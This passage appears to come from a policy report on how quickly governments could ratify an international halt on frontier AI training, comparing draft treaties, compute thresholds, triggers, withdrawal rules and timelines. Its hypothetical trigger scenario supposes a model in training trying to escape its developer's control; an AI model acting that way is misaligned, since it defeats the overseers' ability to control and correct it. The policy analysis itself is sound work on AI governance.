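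Light or familiar duties helped in most of the fast cases, as the table shows. Fredriksson, Sharma and Wollscheid (2024), in *Legal Traditions and the Ratification of the Paris Agreement*, point out that the Paris Agreement does not legally oblige countries to meet the targets they choose. In their study of up to 175 countries, common-law countries, which tend to prefer flexible obligations, were 71 per cent more likely to ratify at any given time than civil-law countries.

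The ESM Treaty is the main exception, but euro area governments had been guaranteeing rescue loans for almost two years by then, so the duty was heavy but not new. The Partial Test Ban Treaty also required a real sacrifice, although it did not ban underground tests. No agreement in the table led three or more reluctant states to accept a new and burdensome restriction within a few months.

Requiring few states to ratify clearly speeds up entry into force, but it does less to explain why individual parliaments hurry. All 17 euro area countries had to approve the larger temporary fund in 2011, and the last did so 35 days after signature. The unanimity rule may even have helped, because it put pressure on each parliament not to cause a collapse. The same rule has not led Italy to ratify the treaty pending since 2021, which it could reject with little immediate risk.

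Temporary measures covered the period before ratification in several cases, including the euro rescue, the NATO accessions and the effort against terrorist financing. These measures made slow ratification less dangerous but did not necessarily speed it up. Provisional application may even have slowed ratification of the Early Notification Convention.

Prior support among governments fits the cases better than any of these conditions. In the fast cases, nearly all the governments whose consent was required already wanted the result, even if one of them held out for concessions. The members of NATO wanted Finland in the alliance, and the euro area's governments wanted the euro to survive. In the pandemic talks, governments wanted different things from the treaty, and the crisis made each side less willing to give way. This explanation is hard to apply in advance, because an outsider may learn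 how much governments want a treaty only from how quickly they ratify it. Before a crisis, the more useful signs are whether they have agreed on a text and whether the states that must ratify have publicly accepted its burdens.

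## Whether crisis speed could replace advance ratification of an AI halt

Governments have not agreed on a text for an AI halt, and neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted the burdens it would bring. The existing drafts, written by researchers, give a fair idea of what parliaments would have to approve, and so of how long a halt might take after a warning. Most of that time would probably go into negotiation, so very fast ratification would mainly help governments that had already agreed on a text.

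### What governments would have to ratify

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would cover any model, civilian or military, trained with more than a set amount of computation. AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would choose that amount and examine the models during development. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether through loss of control, another malfunction or misuse, governments would have to make sure that work on it paused.

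This trigger would stop only the model the institutes had examined. A rival developer could carry on until the institutes reached the same finding about its model. The proposal also leaves open whether one country's institute could make the finding alone. China had no official national institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese institutions did similar work between them.

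*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, has no trigger. Its limits, which depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, would apply once it entered into force.

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
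| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Less than 10²² | Unrestricted |
| More than 10²³, on a model that already existed | Banned |

Sixteen H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would take about a week to perform 10²² operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train its V3 model, so the ban would have covered it. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), parties would not have to enforce the ban on outsiders, but they would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to do so.

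Ratifying this draft today would therefore mean halting today. For states to ratify it in advance of a halt, negotiators would have to add a trigger and decide which duties should apply before it is met. The most useful early duty is probably the chip register. The draft gives each party 120 days after entry into force to list every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it into a declared site. A treaty could start the register at once and leave the training ban dormant until the trigger is met.

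Neither proposal sets a threshold for entry into force. None of the MIRI draft's fifteen articles is devoted to the subject, and Scholefield and colleagues state only that the parties would need to include the United States and China. If negotiators left this gap, the default rule in the Vienna Convention would require the consent of every state that took part in the talks. It would be safer to require only the United States and China to ratify and let other states join later. The others would have to join fairly soon, because MIRI estimates that the next-closest developer would catch up in a couple of years if only those two countries halted.

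#### How a halt would end

Governments are also likely to ask how they could get out of a halt. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from July 2026, reviews existing weapons and environmental treaties and finds none that specifies when its purpose has been achieved and it should end. It recommends limiting AI training for a fixed period. A new organisation, created at the start, would then set the conditions for relaxing the limits.

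The July paper would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the parties would have some time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. The MIRI draft requires twelve months, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. The longer period protects the other parties better but could make a government less willing to ratify.

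The paper points out that the conditions for ending a halt should reflect the real danger and be easy to verify, and that these aims conflict. The conditions for triggering a halt have the same problem. Inspectors could measure the computation used in a training run fairly objectively, but a large run is not necessarily dangerous. Signs that a model is escaping control would reflect the danger much more closely but would be much easier to dispute.

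### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

By early December 2026, no government had signed an agreement limiting the training of frontier models. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which Scholefield and colleagues describe as the first binding international treaty on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but that agreement does not cover training.

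In a March 2026 paper for the London think tank Chatham House, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues wrote that competition between the United States and China had stalled talks on global AI governance. They thought the United States had no incentive to accept international limits on companies it could regulate itself. They also thought China could not accept checks that gave outsiders access to training processes and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

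The MIRI draft would require checks of this kind. Before any training run between the draft's two thresholds, a government would have to give the agreement's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. The staff could also ask for copies of the model. American policy does not seem to have moved much closer to a treaty since March, given the administration's stated preference for cooperating with companies.

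The UN General Assembly has created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel could give governments a shared account of the risks, and they could discuss it at the dialogue. The Assembly did not set up either body to negotiate a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that the UN's habit of working by consensus can reduce an agreement to what the least willing members will accept.

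### How long negotiations might take

In 2023 Oliver Guest, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, forecast how long the United States and China would need to agree on rules for large training runs. AI and its politics have changed a great deal since then, but the forecast is still useful because Guest estimated each step separately.

Guest measured time from the point when both the public and policymakers become alarmed enough about extreme risks from AI to make drastic measures possible. If advocates also pushed hard for an agreement, Guest put the chance of serious negotiations between the United States and China at about 40 per cent. This figure combines a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would informally agree on what they wanted with a 70 per cent chance that they would then start serious talks with China.

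If those talks went ahead and no disaster interrupted them, Guest expected signature about four years after the alarm, with a 90 per cent interval of two to eight years. Guest then estimated a 70 per cent chance that, within six months of signature, the agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it informally.

Guest started from a weighted average of 4.5 years for past negotiations, mostly on security, and shortened it because frightened governments would probably hurry. Guest gave a fifth of the weight to the unusually slow inspection agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Without them the weighted average falls to 3.3 years, so the forecast may be somewhat too long. However, Guest also thought governments might deliberately go slowly while they learned which safety measures worked.

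On the central estimate, governments would take 48 months to sign an agreement and perhaps another six to put it into effect. The split was even more uneven for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which took years to negotiate but was ratified quickly. Most of the fast cases show how quickly governments can complete the shorter stage, after signature.

### Three timelines from the same warning

In this hypothetical scenario, safety institutes report that a model in training has tried to escape its developer's control, and the US and Chinese governments both believe them. The table estimates how many days would pass before inspectors could first confirm that large-scale training had stopped in both countries. All the durations are assumptions.

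| Stage | No text | Agreed text, not ratified | Ratified in advance | Basis for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and signature | 1,460 | 50 | Already complete | Guest's four years; 48 days for the NATO protocols and 49 for the enlarged euro fund |
| Approval, enforcement law and deposit | 130 | 130 | Already complete | 127 days for Congress to approve the 1972 Interim Agreement |
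| Entry into force | 0 | 0 | Already complete | No waiting period |
| Confirming the trigger | – | – | 14 | A guess |
| Listing chips and first checks | 120 | 120 | 7 | The MIRI draft's deadline; a guess where the register already exists |
| Total | 1,710 | 300 | 21 | |

An agreed text removes nearly all the negotiating time, and advance ratification also removes the time needed for approval and deposit. The 21 days also depend on having a chip register and inspectors ready. If governments ratified in advance but didn't start the register until the warning, the last timeline would take 134 days.

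Faster ratification makes little difference when there is no text. If the United States and China ratified a halt in 44 days, as the United States did for Finland's and Sweden's NATO accession, they would save 86 days, which is 5 per cent of the first timeline and more than a quarter of the second.

The first timeline is also the most uncertain. Guest's interval of two to eight years gives totals between 980 and 3,170 days. Governments might move faster in an emergency. After Chernobyl, they went from ordering a draft to signing two conventions in 128 days, and at that speed the total would be 378 days. But those conventions required much less of governments than a halt would.

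Even 300 days is longer than the American lead in AI, which *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts at about seven months. If the United States alone stopped training while both countries ratified, it could lose that lead entirely. Provisional application could start a mutual halt at signature, on day 50. Each government would then have to trust the other for several months, because inspectors would not yet know where all the chips were.

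### What sets a halt apart from the fast cases

The cost would be much higher than in most of those cases. Wilkinson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will have $527 billion in capital spending in 2026, and a halt would make some of that investment less valuable. The MIRI draft would let companies keep running existing models, but it acknowledges that it would impose costs on industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. The ESM Treaty also put large sums at risk, but its members were mostly promising money they might never have to pay, whereas AI developers would lose business from the first day.

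A halt would also have to bind rivals. The Partial Test Ban Treaty bound rivals, but it let each side continue its weapons programme by testing underground. An AI halt with a similar exception would probably fail.

Governments might not agree that there was an emergency. Swedish instruments had detected the fallout from Chernobyl, and NATO's members could all see that Russia had invaded Ukraine, but an AI warning might consist only of test results. Scholefield and colleagues say that small changes in the wording of test questions can significantly change how a model performs, and the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A developer facing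 a costly halt would surely argue that passing such a test did not prove its model dangerous.

Righetti suggests designing tests around what would persuade policymakers. One example is a randomised trial of whether people without expertise could create a biological weapon. Governments could agree on some of these tests before a crisis, which might shorten later arguments about the evidence.

Finally, a halt needs verification, which the test-ban negotiators avoided and the NATO protocols did not require. Inspectors would have to find chips and check how they were being used. The MIRI draft also restricts research, because better methods have cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. It would let inspectors interview researchers, and the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 of them. The United States and China would each have to believe that the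 other had declared all its data centres.

None of the fast cases combined all of these difficulties.

### The case for waiting

Some people might still prefer to wait, because governments rarely agree to painful restrictions until something has frightened them. Most states joined the Terrorist Financing Convention, for example, only after the September 2001 attacks. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty now, but they concede that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm. They therefore propose requiring companies to report harmful incidents, so that the evidence reaches the public.

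Waiting might also produce better terms. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to create a dangerous model, as the MIRI draft acknowledges. Limits set today would not cover some dangerous models if developers found a way to build them with much less computation. Negotiators who had seen a real failure could write rules that addressed it.

The cases support the first argument better than the second. When governments hurried, as they did with the 1986 nuclear conventions and the Partial Test Ban Treaty, they tended to settle for terms everyone could accept, and those terms sometimes fell short of what the danger required.

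The alarm might also fade before the negotiations ended. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the opportunity a crisis creates can close as attention moves elsewhere. The WHO's COVID-19 emergency lasted about three years and three months, shorter than Guest's central estimate for an AI agreement.

MIRI's draft also argues against waiting. If a developer has already trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, banning new training is too late. Governments would also have to control where that model runs, which would require more intrusive measures. By then, chips would have spread to more places, and some governments might have built secret data centres.

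Waiting could still work if the first serious incident were frightening but limited and came several years before a worse one. A government probably could not count on either condition.

### The case for preparing a text

Wilkinson and colleagues agree that a crisis may be necessary, but think that the result depends on what governments have ready. They compare three crises:

- The financial crisis of 2007–08 hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the staff and powers to respond. Governments went on to create the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system, and stricter capital rules for banks.
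- The WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in a single day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could coordinate the response because others respected its expertise. Britain reformed its own arrangements afterwards, but little changed internationally, since no institution had the authority to act.
- COVID-19 did far more harm than either. Governments argued about its origin and competed for vaccines, and the WHO had no means of enforcing a common response.

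Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions. The last column of the table below applies these conditions to a warning that comes from tests, before any visible damage. That column is a judgement and does not come from their paper.

| Condition | Financial crisis | AI warning from tests |
|---|---|---|
| The problem is clear and undeniable | Banks failed in public | Experts may dispute the results |
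| It harms all major powers equally | Every major economy suffered | One country's company may be to blame |
| It involves experts whom people already trust | Central bankers and regulators | Safety institutes, which are new and mostly advisory |
| Ways to coordinate already exist | Finance ministries and the G20 | A UN panel, a UN dialogue and a network of institutes |

An AI failure that damaged banks or power grids in several countries would meet more of these conditions than a warning that came in time to prevent it. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on a crisis to create support for a halt.

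Because governments have little time in a crisis, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend "off-the-shelf" treaties. Governments would agree beforehand on the main duties, the wording and a general approach to compliance. They would write the text in modules, so they could choose the parts that suited the crisis, and rely on existing bodies where possible. Their main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. The United States had led the drafting years before other governments were willing to adopt it.

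The paper has better evidence on preparation in general than on treaties. Governments created the Financial Stability Board and the new bank rules without a treaty that parliaments had to ratify, and WannaCry did not lead to a treaty. The Kigali Amendment did not follow a sudden crisis, and it entered into force only in January 2019, more than two years after its adoption.

The agreements that states ratified fastest all built on an earlier text, which suggests that states would also ratify an AI halt faster if governments had already agreed on a text. The drafts from MIRI and from Scholefield and colleagues are a start, but no government has accepted them.

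Governments might be willing to prepare a text because it would commit them to very little. Wilkinson and colleagues see this as an advantage, and would leave questions about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments were ready to approve the treaty. But disagreements over such questions blocked a complete test ban in 1963 and are still holding up the Pandemic Agreement. A draft that left out inspections would need far more than the 50 days in the second timeline.

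Parliaments could also act on a draft before anyone signed it, as Denmark's did in 2022. Congress could authorise the president to join a halt that met certain conditions, and pass the enforcement law at the same time. If China was ready to approve at once, this would shorten the second timeline from 300 days to about 170, though either government could still refuse to sign.

### The case for ratifying in advance

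A state that has already ratified a halt can no longer demand concessions for ratifying it. If the United States and China had not ratified before an AI warning, each could hold out for concessions while dangerous training continued, as Türkiye did over Sweden's NATO membership. Advance ratification would move this bargaining to a time when delay did less harm.

#### Governments may refuse now

The MIRI draft acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The revised ESM Treaty and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty are also discouraging precedents for ratification without an emergency.

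Supporters can reply that a dormant halt requires less of governments than an immediate one, because a government that thinks the trigger unlikely gives up little by accepting it. But a government that thinks the trigger likely may feel that it is signing away its lead. Inspectors would also have to know where the chips were before the warning, so China would face, from the start, some of the outside checks that Wilkinson and colleagues think it cannot accept.

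#### The terms may go out of date

Suppose governments ratified a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and each year developers needed only a third as many operations as the year before to reach the same ability. After five years, the limit would allow a model as capable as one that would have needed 243 times the limit when the treaty was ratified. But a limit low enough to be safe in five years might look absurdly strict to a parliament today.

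To deal with this, Scholefield and colleagues would let the safety institutes revise the threshold. The MIRI draft would let the director-general of the agreement's technical body change it immediately if waiting posed a security risk. That change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, approved it. Parliaments would then be approving a limit that officials could later change, so their members would probably want safeguards like those Germany's Constitutional Court required for the ESM Treaty.

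#### Governments may dispute the trigger

A state that could no longer withhold its ratification might instead deny that the trigger had occurred, so much would depend on who decided whether it had. On the MIRI draft's Executive Council, either country could veto a change. Under that draft the training ban is already in force, so a veto helps preserve it, but in a treaty with a dormant ban the same veto could stop the halt from starting.

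An automatic trigger would avoid this. Similarly, banks that score above a certain level on a scale of importance to the financial system automatically face closer supervision and higher capital requirements. But a bank's size and connections are easier to measure than an AI model's intentions. As a compromise, either country's safety institute could start a short pause, perhaps of thirty days, and both governments would have to agree to extend it. Each country would then risk the other raising a false alarm to interrupt its work.

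#### A state can still leave or cheat

North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. To deter countries from doing the same with AI, the MIRI draft would let other parties take "protective actions" against dangerous AI projects, including cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. Those threats might worry a small country, but they would be hard to believe against the United States or China because both have nuclear weapons.

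*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* expects less of enforcement. Unless governments could shut down one another's chips, it expects the great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. Ratification would still help, because exit rules can delay a departure, as they did when the United States first left the Paris Agreement. If an AI halt required twelve months' notice of withdrawal, the other parties would have that long to respond, provided the departing state waited before resuming training.

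#### Ratifying part of a halt first

Governments that would not accept a dormant ban might accept some of the preparations for one. The MIRI draft describes a staged approach in which the United States and China would first set up secure communication channels, disclose their data centres to each other in confidence and give notice of major training runs. They would later test ways of checking how chips are used. These steps would let each side check the accuracy of the other's declarations before having to rely on them.

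If governments had already completed the register and agreed on a text, the second timeline would take 187 days. If their legislatures had also approved the draft in advance, it would take about 57 days, most of them for the final talks before signature. Either the United States or China could still refuse at that point, or demand something in return for agreeing.
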